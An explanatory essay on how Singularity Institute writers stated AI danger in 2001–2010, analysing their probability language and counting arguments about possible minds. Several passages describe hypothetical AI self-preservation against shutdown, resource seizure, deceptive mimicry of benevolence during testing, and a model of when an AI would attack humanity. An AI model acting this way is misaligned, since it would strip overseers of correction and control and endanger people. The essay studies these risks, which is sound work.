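# "Unfriendly by Default" Without a Number: How Friendly AI Writers Stated the Danger, 2001–2010

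## What was the Singularity Institute, and what did it mean by Friendly and unfriendly AI?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit that worked under that name from 2000 to 2013 on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Its principal writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that such a machine would be disastrous for humanity unless its makers had deliberately and correctly designed it to be benevolent. He called a machine that met this standard "Friendly AI". He described the danger of failing to meet it in words such as "probably", not as a numerical probability.

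### The Institute and its readers

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky, who was then twenty, founded the Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. On its tax forms, the Institute stated that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and from 2006 it ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University, a separate organisation, took over the Summit in December 2012, and the Institute agreed to give up its name to avoid confusion between the two. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013, as MIRI (2013) announced.

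For most of the decade Yudkowsky was the main author of the Institute's work on Friendly AI. Other names, most often Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, became frequent in 2009, when the Institute set up a programme for visiting fellows. The Institute was tiny. Staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the four full-time employees earned a combined $226,000 or so and that the fellows cost about $15,000 a month. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor went through the tax filings and found a handful of rich supporters rather than the broad base of small gifts he or she had expected. Three of these supporters gave $323,000 in 2007, which was most of what the public contributed that year.

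Nobody seems to have counted the readers of the Institute's papers, but there is indirect evidence of how widely they were read. In 2006 Yudkowsky announced a new introduction to the subject on eight mailing lists, several of them for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human abilities. The standard university textbook on AI, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first mentioned Friendly AI in its third edition, which Timelines dates to December 2009. The Summits reached far more people, both in person and through recordings, but they covered emerging technology in general.

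### Friendly, hostile and indifferent

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He meant this to include machines far beyond human ability, so he rejected designs that are safe only because the machine is not very clever or because its makers have given it false beliefs. Such designs might work well for a time, but he thought they were certain to fail eventually. The term did not require copying the human instinct for friendship. He sometimes summed up the aim for human listeners as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but added that the phrase would be useless as an instruction to a machine.

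Nine years later, the emphasis had moved from conduct to motive. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) describe Friendly AI as AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". They focus on motives because nobody can guarantee outcomes. An engineer who inspects the program of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, cannot tell that it will win, but can tell that it searches for winning positions. They explain stability with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want people killed. An AI that can rewrite its own program should likewise tend to keep its original goals, as long as it can foresee what each change would do. The argument applies to bad goals as much as to good ones, which is why the first design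 matters so much. Yudkowsky also used "Friendly AI" for the knowledge needed to produce such a design, so one could study Friendly AI without having one.

An AI could be unfriendly in the Institute's sense without being hostile to people or having any feelings about them. The 2001 text opens with the question of whether a future AI will be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and the Institute's warnings came to focus mainly on the uncaring kind. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismiss the robot rebellion, in which machines come to resent their low status, as science fiction. They argue that resentment is a primate trait, which an AI would have no reason to develop spontaneously. In their account, competition for resources is enough to make an AI dangerous. People need energy and matter to stay alive, and a very capable AI could find other uses for both. If those uses served its goals better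 than supporting human life did, people would be unlikely to survive.

Even an innocent goal could lead an AI to do great harm. In 2001, Yudkowsky had a sceptic describe an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts the entire Solar System into computing hardware to do so, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky, who was hopeful at the time, replied that everyone who hears the story immediately recognises this behaviour as unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might avoid it.

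A powerful AI is "unfriendly" if its actions would harm humanity, whatever its attitude toward people. "Unfriendly by default" is the claim that a powerful AI would do such harm unless it was built with a correct design for benevolence.

### Superhuman AI and the intelligence explosion

The Institute took superhuman AI to mean a machine that surpasses people at intellectual work in general, not just at one task, as a pocket calculator does. The usual definition comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever (quoted in Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone's 2023 history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). Later writers, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, say "superintelligence".

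Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be better at it than people are. It could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said that it would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later argument about Friendly AI is about that condition. The "singularity" in the Institute's name is a looser word for the same prospect, a point beyond which technical progress becomes too fast to follow.

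Good's reasoning does not settle how fast the explosion would go. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns can be finished within two years. If every redesign instead takes a year and brings half the improvement of the last, progress levels off. Yudkowsky and colleagues recognised that the designer's growing skill would speed progress up and that running out of easy improvements would slow it down, and they called the rate "hard to estimate". They still expected it to be high, partly because if software is the obstacle, there may be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies of the AI by the time somebody overcomes it.

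A "hard takeoff" is a very fast rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability. Yudkowsky was already arguing from this possibility in 2004, in a reply on the SL4 mailing list to a colleague who expected AI companies to have some profitable years before the upheaval. He wrote in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that if an AI somewhat below human level can begin to improve itself and then rapidly becomes far more capable, the profitable decade "does not exist". People would also lose the years in which they might notice a fault and correct it.

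An existential catastrophe is an event that ends intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation recovered fully, but an event that left people permanently helpless and dependent on a badly designed machine might, even if nobody died.

### The texts, and a change of mind

The earliest of the main texts is *Creating Friendly AI*, which is almost as long as a book. Version 1.0 appeared on 15 June 2001. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* followed in about May 2004, at first under the title *Collective Volition*. It is about which values a Friendly AI should have. According to Burden and colleagues, it proposes that the machine should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes then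 agreed.

Yudkowsky next wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* surveys the psychology of human error. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* is the fullest statement of the case in this period. Timelines dates the writing to 2005, but the drafts became public on 4 June 2006, when Yudkowsky (2006) shared links to both in *Two draft papers*. He advised anyone planning to read both to begin with the one on biases. He described the AI chapter as "The new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked that links to *Creating Friendly AI* point to it from then on. A Korean translation of the AI chapter follows a draft dated 31 August 2006, so he had revised it, or at least changed its date, since June. Oxford University Press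 published the book in 2008.

By then Yudkowsky was writing essays almost daily for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started in 2006. His essays from 2008 and early 2009 discuss AI at length and include a long public disagreement with Hanson about how sudden its rise would be. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to start his own site, *LessWrong*. The last of the main texts is the Institute's short brief on reducing long-term catastrophic risks, by Yudkowsky, Salamon, Shulman and others. Its printed citation is dated 2010. Current copies carry the Institute's later name and a web reference last checked in May 2012, so someone edited the document later, but there is no reason to doubt the original year.

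When Yudkowsky wrote the 2001 text, he was not yet as pessimistic as he later became. In the late 1990s he expected superhuman AI to bring immense benefits, and he recalls in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008) that he had assumed any step towards it was "a pure good without a hint of danger". Small doubts began in 2000 and led him to Friendly AI as a contingency plan. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates the real break to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 design and saw that it would have wiped out the human species. This account relies on his memories, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he admits he is unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year".

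The June 2006 message gives no reason for retiring *Creating Friendly AI*, but Yudkowsky's change of mind is a likely one. Burden and colleagues note that he came to regard most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete. It would therefore be unfair to treat a sentence from 2001 as his settled view, and the 2008 chapter is better evidence of that view.

### Degrees of belief

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something. Someone on the way to the station might put the chance that they left the oven on at 0.05, or 5%. The oven is either on or off, so the number describes what the person knows, and calling home to check would change it.

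A verbal probability expresses in words how likely someone thinks something is. If a friend says, "I'll probably come to dinner," one host might take this to mean a little better than an even chance, and another might take it to mean nine chances in ten. Both are correct readings of "probably," but the hosts will buy different amounts of food.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on only 50, the forecaster is overconfident. A single dry day proves very little, since a 70% forecast allows for dry days, so testing calibration requires many forecasts with known results.

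It also matters what a degree of belief is about. "If the heating fails in January, the pipes will freeze" is a conditional claim. A householder can be nearly sure of it and still think frozen pipes unlikely this winter, because the boiler is new. "The pipes will freeze this winter" is unconditional, and to judge it the householder needs to know about the boiler as well. Most of the Institute's warnings were of the conditional kind. Write A for "someone builds superhuman AI without a correct Friendly design" and C for "existential catastrophe". The overall chance of C is then

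P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A),

where P(C | A) means the probability of C supposing that A is true. A writer who says that A would almost surely lead to C has spoken only about P(C | A). With P(C | A) at 0.9 and P(A) at 0.1, figures chosen purely for the arithmetic, unfriendly AI contributes 0.09 to the total; with P(A) at 0.8 it contributes 0.72.

In the message of December 2004, Yudkowsky warned against the opposite mistake, which is counting the same doubt more than once. His example was a coin that may be biased to land heads 90% of the time. People are tempted to bring up their uncertainty about the bias at each toss, and to conclude that three heads in a row are very unlikely. Suppose one is 60% sure of the bias and otherwise takes the coin to be fair. Discounting at every toss gives (0.6 × 0.9)³, or about 16%. But the coin is either biased for all three tosses or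 for none, so the doubt should be counted once, which gives 0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.5³, or about 49%. Yudkowsky complained that people reasoned about AI in the same way. After granting that powerful AI was likely, they brought up their doubt about it again at each further step, and so never got as far as planning for the case they had themselves called likely.

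## What did its writings say about the danger, and how strongly?

People who warn about AI may be making claims about any of four things: what share of possible minds would be friendly to people, what follows if someone builds superhuman AI without a correct Friendly design, how likely a catastrophe is overall, and how AI compares with other dangers. These claims are largely independent. Being sure of a conditional claim does not settle the overall likelihood, which also depends on how likely the condition is. Ranking the dangers does not settle it either, since an astronomer can rank large asteroids above every other natural hazard while expecting no impact for millions of years. The Institute's main texts contain plenty of conditional claims and comparisons, very little about overall likelihood, and almost nothing about the share of possible minds that would be friendly.

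### *Creating Friendly AI* (2001)

The strongest sentence in the 2001 text comes in a discussion of what programmers should do if their AI begins a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky wrote that an "unFriendly" AI with more than human ability "probably counts as a total loss for humanity", even if its makers lock it in a basement with no Internet access and only a text terminal. If it gets loose on the Internet, he wrote, it is "definitely" a total loss. He did not argue for either claim there. He asked readers to accept both for the moment, because he considered the results of failure part of the theory of the Singularity, not of Friendly AI.

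The strength of this claim depends on what "unFriendly" means. In his glossary Yudkowsky applied the word both to an AI built without Friendly AI design principles and to one whose Friendliness has failed catastrophically. He added, as an intuitive guide, that an unFriendly superhuman AI "exterminates humanity" and takes people apart for spare atoms. If that is what the word means, the sentence is true by definition, because an AI that exterminates humanity is a total loss. The sentence is a substantive claim only if "unFriendly" describes how the AI was built. It then means that building an AI without the right principles ends in disaster. Yet Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. He mentioned "unplanned" Friendliness as a possibility that a cautious engineer should ignore, and he thought that even an incomplete design had a substantially better chance than none of producing a Friendly AI by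 accident.

He said less about how likely a catastrophe was. He judged that Douglas Lenat had taken a "real (albeit tiny) risk" in switching on Eurisko, an early program that could improve its own rules of thumb. He compared this risk with the worry among Manhattan Project scientists that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, an outcome allegedly given a probability of three in one million before the first test. "Definitely a total loss" is therefore compatible with a very small overall risk.

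Yudkowsky also wrote that "most forms of unFriendly AI" would be what Bostrom calls a "Bang", a sudden disaster in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct. Bostrom listed eleven such disasters in order of probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. The fourth most likely disaster could have almost any probability, such as 10% or one in ten thousand. The percentages in this part of the text are illustrations, not estimates for AI. For example, Yudkowsky worried that people might prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% existential risk, with a 5% chance of escaping risk altogether, to the certainty of facing a 20% risk, even though the first option carries a total risk of 85.5% (0.95 × 0.9).

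Other alarming passages are design assumptions, not necessarily predictions. An engineer might design a toll bridge for ten times the traffic they expect. Yudkowsky likewise told designers to assume a takeoff of weeks or hours and to leave no room for a single irrecoverable mistake. But he also said he believed that a very fast takeoff was "actually the most likely scenario".

These warnings appear alongside passages far more optimistic than the later texts. Yudkowsky hoped to win "cleanly, safely", and to be able to look back and say the project had never come close to losing. He predicted that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a careless rival would gain little speed by leaving it out. This would hold only until computing power became abundant enough for trial and error to replace design. After that, he thought, humanity might survive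 competition among ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

He had argued elsewhere that AI is "intrinsically safer than nanotechnology", the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He thought it was more important that safe AI would reduce the risk of nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the risk of AI. He answered the question of whether AIs would serve their own goals instead of humanity's with "What goals? Where would these goals come from?"

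### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004)

Three years later Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasted Friendly AI with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species". He listed four ways to solve the easier problem. Researchers can tack together components that work, without understanding why, until the result begins to improve itself. They can use a method such as directed evolution, which breeds programs by trial and selection and does not keep the programs' goals stable. They can build an AI that preserves its goal through every revision, but give it a goal that does not do what they think it does. Or they can rely on brute computing power, which keeps growing and reduces the brilliance required. Researchers might do any of these in an ordinary attempt to build AI, without wishing to harm anyone.

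Yudkowsky thought the hard part of Friendly AI was designing a framework for a lasting goal that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". He stated his examples less strongly, using "may". An AI whose goal is a reward button, which users press when pleased, "may" fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward. One trained to make humans smile "may" end up with a goal that tiny smiley faces would satisfy.

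This compares how difficult two tasks are, which doesn't establish how likely either outcome is. Burning a house down is easier than building one, yet most houses stand. The analogy is limited, because people seldom burn a house down by trying to build it. If the careless routes to powerful AI all end in extinction, and are easier than the careful one, a careless team will tend to build it first unless something slows that team down. The comparison doesn't show how many teams are on those routes or how far they have to go.

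In 2001 Yudkowsky noted that growing computer power makes AI easier to build but does not obviously make Friendliness easier. He judged that AI still took more genius than Friendliness did, and he hoped this would remain true when AI first became feasible, because anyone able to build the machine would then have a good chance of making it safe. In 2004 he asked whether humanity could field even "a non-pathetic force", and wrote that there was as yet no prospect of the species "putting up a fight before we go down". He was complaining about people who debate an AI's values before anyone knows how to build values in, and he went on to say that the goal was to win, though the remark sounds like a forecast of defeat when taken alone.

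### The AI chapter (drafted in 2006, published in 2008)

Yudkowsky (2006) opens his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* with the claim that "by far the greatest" danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. He writes that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is "not deadly, of itself", so long as the researchers are aware of their ignorance. The mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly, however, "implies an obvious path to global catastrophe".

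This adds a condition that the 2001 sentence lacks, since the danger now depends on what the builders believe as well as what they build. A path is also only a way something could happen. To judge how often people would follow it, we would need to know how common the mistaken belief is among those able to build such a machine, and how many of them would discover the mistake in time.

Yudkowsky was blunter later in the chapter. He supposed that an unFriendly AI has molecular nanotechnology and can rearrange all the matter in the solar system. He called this "fatal for us" unless the AI specifically takes account of the effect on existing things such as people. He used no probability word, but his claim depended on two large suppositions.

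Yudkowsky made the strongest comparison near the end, where he described "the challenge of smarter-than-human intelligence" as "probably the single most dangerous risk we face". He called AI "one road into that challenge", so the ranking seems to cover enhanced human brains as well. He expected people to take the AI road because he thought building AI would be easier than enhancing brains, just as building a 747 from scratch is easier than scaling up a bird. The word "probably" means he was fairly confident that this risk ranks first. It doesn't mean that the catastrophe will probably happen, since a 3% risk would rank first if no other exceeded 2%. He did not explain whether "most dangerous" means most likely to happen or worst when likelihood and damage are combined. In the same sentence as the ranking, he called smarter intelligence the way out of humanity's "high-mortality phase", so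 he also saw it as a way to escape the other risks.

Just before this, Yudkowsky came nearest to an overall forecast. He suspected that humanity's alternatives "boil down to becoming smarter or becoming extinct", though he admitted that his argument for this "contains holes". If future minds show the same mixture of foolishness and wisdom as past ones, he wrote, people might last another century, "but not another million years", because small risks compound. If the yearly chance of extinction is a constant p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, the chance of lasting a million years is about 37%; when p is one in a hundred thousand, it is about one in 22,000. These illustrative figures show why he wanted each risk driven down to "nearly zero".

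His forecast combines the risks of nuclear war, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and rogue AI without estimating each separately. It also applies to a world in which minds get no wiser than they are now. Readers can therefore learn very little from it about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### *Value is Fragile* (2009) and the brief of 2010

Yudkowsky opened *Value is Fragile*, an essay he posted in January 2009, with the most sweeping sentence in these texts. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals and from the higher standards by which people judge their morals. He added that such a future would, "with very high probability", look dull. He asked readers to imagine a mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition, which might replay one perfect experience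 until the end of time. Another mind might enjoy the feeling of discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything. He pointed to about 75% of his earlier posts on *Overcoming Bias* for the full defence, and said that for now he would "just deliver the conclusion".

This claim is also conditional, but its condition extends to any future, and the bad outcome is now the loss of everything that people would find worthwhile, rather than the loss of humanity as in the 2001 sentence. A reader could accept all of Yudkowsky's predictions about how such minds would behave and still dispute his view of what has worth. He also left open how complete the inheritance must be. He wrote that losing any one of several values would ruin the future, though some losses would not, and he did not list which.

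Yudkowsky and colleagues were more guarded in 2010. They concluded only that human survival "would become unlikely" because of competition for resources. They wrote that "a broad range of AI designs" might look safe at first but "could cause human extinction" if developed to the point of an intelligence explosion. The word "could" commits them to little more than the possibility. They also discussed whether AI would reach that point. Because nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, they said they "can't have much confidence" that it would arrive within a few decades, but they refused to rule it out.

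| Date | Text | Wording | Kind of claim | Condition or scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | "probably counts as a total loss for humanity" | Conditional | A superhuman AI is unFriendly, even in confinement |
| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | "definitely a total loss for humanity" | Conditional | The same AI is loose on the Internet |
| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | "number four out of eleven" | Comparison with other risks | Bostrom's list of sudden extinctions, by probability |
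| 2004 | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | "the easier problem of wiping out the human species" | Comparison, but of difficulty | None |
| 2006/2008 | AI chapter | "an obvious path to global catastrophe" | Conditional | People wrongly believe that an AI will be friendly |
| 2006/2008 | AI chapter | "probably the single most dangerous risk we face" | Comparison with other risks | Smarter-than-human intelligence by any road |
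| 2006/2008 | AI chapter | "becoming smarter or becoming extinct" | Overall likelihood | All risks together, over the very long run |
| 2009 | *Value is Fragile* | "will contain almost nothing of worth" | Conditional | The future lacks detailed inheritance from human morals |
| 2009 | *Value is Fragile* | "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" | Share of possible minds | Concerns the taste for novelty |
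| 2010 | Brief on catastrophic risks | "human survival would become unlikely" | Conditional | AIs have better uses for the energy people need |
| 2010 | Brief on catastrophic risks | "could cause human extinction" | Conditional | A broad range of designs reaches an intelligence explosion |

### Did the Institute say that most possible minds are unfriendly?

None of these texts states the danger as "most possible minds are unfriendly", though that might seem a fair summary of the Institute's position. Yudkowsky came near it in the AI chapter, where he asked readers to imagine a map of mind design space with all human minds in a tiny circle in one corner. He used the map to argue that people cannot predict an AI by asking what they would do in its place, and he did not mark which regions are friendly. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote of selecting a Friendly AI from an "enormous design space",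 again without saying what share of it is friendly. They also wrote that "most random changes to values" would be even less desirable than no change, but that claim is about changing existing values, not about how many possible minds are unfriendly.

The closest match is in *Value is Fragile*, where Yudkowsky argued that "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found over and over. An expected utility maximiser scores every outcome by its own standard and chooses the action with the highest average score. His claim is about the share of such agents that lack a human taste for novelty. He also wrote that human values "do not emerge in all possible minds", which would be true even if only one possible mind lacked them.

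Together, these passages support the summary. If a future without detailed human values is worthless, and only a small share of possible minds have those values, then most possible minds would make a worthless future. Yudkowsky very likely accepted both premises. But the summary is an inference from his writings, and a critic who attacks it should not present it as his wording.

He also had little need for a count of friendly minds. He pointed out in the chapter that civil engineers do not have to predict whether an arbitrary structure will carry a 30-ton vehicle, because they can design a bridge that they know will. For the same reason, even an exact figure for the share of friendly minds would leave open which minds people are likely to build.

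### Did the wording harden?

The conditional claim had little room to grow stronger after 2001, when it already contained the word "definitely". But Yudkowsky changed his view of how hard it would be to avoid the condition. In *Creating Friendly AI* he wrote that once an AI can learn Friendliness, mistakes in the particular values its programmers give it are "small risks", and that a mature AI would find and correct the programmers' unconscious prejudices. He later wrote in *Value is Fragile*, "A single blow and all value shatters."

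These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the earlier one assumes an AI that wants to correct its values and the later one concerns values that are permanently missing. But his attention had moved from how an AI might repair its values to how easily they could be lost. The texts of 2001 and 2004 differ sharply in tone, and the break he later described, in late 2002, falls between them. In the notation used earlier, he treated P(C | A) as near its maximum from the start, and his growing pessimism was mainly about P(A), the chance that somebody builds the machine without the right design.

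The 2010 brief is too cautious to fit a pattern of steadily stronger claims. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that they did not see it as their job to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or poorly, because if the outcome were predetermined, there would be no point in trying to intervene. This caution may reflect tact, since the brief invites potential co-authors and visiting fellows, or differences of opinion among its seven authors.

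## Does it follow from "most possible minds are unfriendly" that catastrophe is likely?

Even if only one possible mind in a billion would be friendly to people, it would not follow that catastrophe is likely, because nobody builds an AI by picking a design at random. To forecast catastrophe, one must also show that the other minds would do harm and not just be odd, and explain how builders end up with one design instead of another. Yudkowsky and his allies argued that such minds would do harm. How builders arrive at a design is harder to settle, and people were still disputing it in 2026.

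### The map of minds

Yudkowsky's best-known picture of mind design space, the set of all possible designs for a mind, is in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). People kept asking him what AIs would be like, and he called this a trick question because it treats AIs as a single kind of thing. Humans are a single kind because they all share one brain architecture, but he compared "AI" to a word for "everything that isn't a duck". He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, since two AI programs need not share anything like the molecular machinery that people and petunias have both kept, almost unchanged, for two billion years.

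All humans fit into a tiny dot, as on the map in the AI chapter. Around the dot is a small region of minds that are smarter than humans but still recognisably people, and around that is a larger region for what those minds might become. The rest of the map is minds in general. The whole map lies within a still wider space of optimisation processes, which are systems that hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. That wider space includes natural selection, which is not a mind.

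Yudkowsky explained in the AI chapter why the human dot is so small. If an organ needs ten genes and each gene is present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 will have the complete organ. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone in the species carries the genes for it, and this applies to brains as well as hearts.

Yudkowsky then limited the possible minds to those whose full design fits into a trillion bits, or about 125 gigabytes. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion such designs, a number about 300 billion digits long. Each design is a possible exception to any claim that all minds do something, or that none do, so he concluded that people should avoid both kinds of claim.

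This is an equally good reason to distrust anyone who says that every sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind and anyone who says that every such machine will be hostile. In the AI chapter, Yudkowsky used the same logic against people who called Friendly AI impossible. He pointed out that they were making a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, some of which are nice.

The trillion-bit argument cannot show how common friendly minds are, because it concerns only claims about all minds, which a single exception refutes. If one design in a billion is friendly, there are still about 2 to the power of 999,999,999,970 friendly designs, since dividing by a billion removes only about thirty of the trillion bits. A huge number of designs also cannot falsify a claim that is true by logic, such as the claim that no mind will ever find an even prime number greater than two.

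Yudkowsky gave the same warning in the AI chapter, where he told readers not to "spread quantifiers over all possible minds". A quantifier is a word such as "all", "some" or "none". "Most" is also a quantifier, so "most possible minds are unfriendly" is very close to the kind of sentence he advised against. He wanted people to create one particular AI that its makers could justifiably say would have good effects, as with the engineers and their bridge.

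### Why a strange mind might be a harmful one

A mind very different from a human one might spend its time on something harmless. Friendly AI writers use two further premises to try to rule this out, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel publicly doubted in 2010.

One premise is that people's ultimate values are "extremely complicated", as Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote, adding that nobody can see this just by looking inward. If *Value is Fragile* is also right that one missing value can ruin the future, getting almost every value right is not enough. As a toy example, suppose that human values consist of thirty yes-or-no features and that a design has an even chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. About one design in a billion gets all thirty right. If a design could get up to three wrong and still be acceptable, the share would be one in 237,000, which is over 4,500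 times as large.

The toy calculation also assumes that the features are independent. They would not be in an AI that had learned its values from people, since whatever led it to get one feature right would probably help with the others. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested a similar approach in 2010, in which an AI might learn human values by observing people, asking them questions and scanning their brains, instead of starting from a fixed list.

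The other premise is that most goals give an AI reasons to gain resources and resist interference. It comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AIs of any design will have certain "drives". By this he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He used a chess-playing robot as his example when he presented the paper in March 2008 (transcript posted as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

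The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so being off is a very poor outcome by its own standard, and it will act to prevent it. It will also guard its goal against change, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse the pill. And it will try to get more space, time, energy and matter, which are useful "for almost all goals". Unless its goal takes account of other people, it has no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them, and Omohundro said it would behave like a sociopath obsessed with chess.

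He assumed that a powerful AI would pursue its goals consistently, and he also argued for this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without being better off. An AI able to inspect and rewrite its own program would have reason to remove such flaws before anyone could exploit them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the premise more carefully. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is right, making an AI smarter will not by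 itself move its goals closer to human ones. But Bostrom noted that the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, not which are easy to build.

An agent that finds something useful will not necessarily go to any lengths to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that many AIs would pursue power even if it meant permanently disempowering humanity.

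Carl Shulman, one of the Institute's own writers, had looked at part of this gap much earlier, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). He argued that whether a powerful AI attacks depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperation compared with aggression, given that aggression might fail. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one 0, and peaceful coexistence c. Attacking is then the better choice only if its chance of success is greater than c. An AI with modest needs might get 0.99 of everything it wants through peace, and would attack only if it were more than 99% sure of winning. An AI that wants every atom in the solar system might put c at 0.001, and would attack if its chance of winning were anything above 0.1%.

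Shulman therefore suggested that if people could not build robustly safe AI, they could reduce the risk by building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy. This would help least against an AI so capable that it was practically certain to win a conflict with people. Even a small unmet demand could then lead it to turn against them, unless it also had some regard for them.

### From a share to a probability

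Suppose both premises hold and one design in a billion is friendly. The chance of getting a friendly AI then depends on how the builders' methods treat friendly and unfriendly designs. Let s be the share of designs that are friendly, and let k be the number of times likelier the builders are to end up with any given friendly design than with any given unfriendly one. The chance of a friendly result is

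P(friendly) = ks / (ks + 1 − s).

With s fixed at one in a billion, the answer can be almost anything.

| How strongly the process favours friendly designs (k) | Chance of a friendly result |
|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | about 1 in 2 |
| 1 trillion | about 999 in 1,000 |

Ordinary engineering regularly improves on chance by far more than a factor of a trillion. Yudkowsky's own example in the AI chapter is the Toyota Corolla. Only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange a Corolla's atoms would make a working car, but Toyota's designers succeed because they are trying to build a car, not arranging atoms at random. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by the blogger SE Gyges, compares counting arguments about AI with the creationist argument that proteins cannot have evolved because so few of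 the possible chains of amino acids do anything useful. The creationist argument leaves out natural selection, which does not pick chains at random.

Yudkowsky would have replied that Toyota's engineers know what a car is and can crash as many prototypes as they like. He thought that AI researchers had no comparable understanding of friendliness and might get only one attempt. This is a serious reason to think k is small, but it is a claim about researchers and their methods, which counting possible minds can't establish. Bostrom lists two ways of predicting an AI's goals that such a count leaves out. The designers may be competent enough to give the AI the goal they intended, or the AI may be copied from a human brain and inherit human motives.

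Builders who lack a theory of friendliness can still test their machines and discard those that behave badly. If every friendly design passes the tests and one unfriendly design in a thousand also passes, testing gives a k of 1,000, which raises the chance of a friendly result only to one in a million. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might "actively mimic safe benevolence" until it became powerful, because otherwise its makers would destroy it and it could not achieve its goals. Testing does not help against designs that pass every test by pretending, because k is then 1. Much of the present dispute is about how likely such pretence is.

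### Antipredictions

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008), Yudkowsky described the "antiprediction", a statement that sounds like a bold forecast but follows from ignorance spread over many possibilities. This idea might seem to justify inferring a probability of catastrophe from the share of possible minds that are unfriendly.

Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a news story about a new Australian lottery, in which a reporter asked a man how likely he was to win and he answered, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't." The man was using the principle of indifference, which tells people to give each possibility equal probability when they have no reason to favour any. According to Yudkowsky, he should have applied it to every combination of balls rather than to the two outcomes "win" and "not win". In a lottery that draws six balls from 45, a single ticket covers one of 8,145,060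 combinations. Telling a hopeful player "You will not win" therefore only means treating his combination like any other, though he may find it presumptuous.

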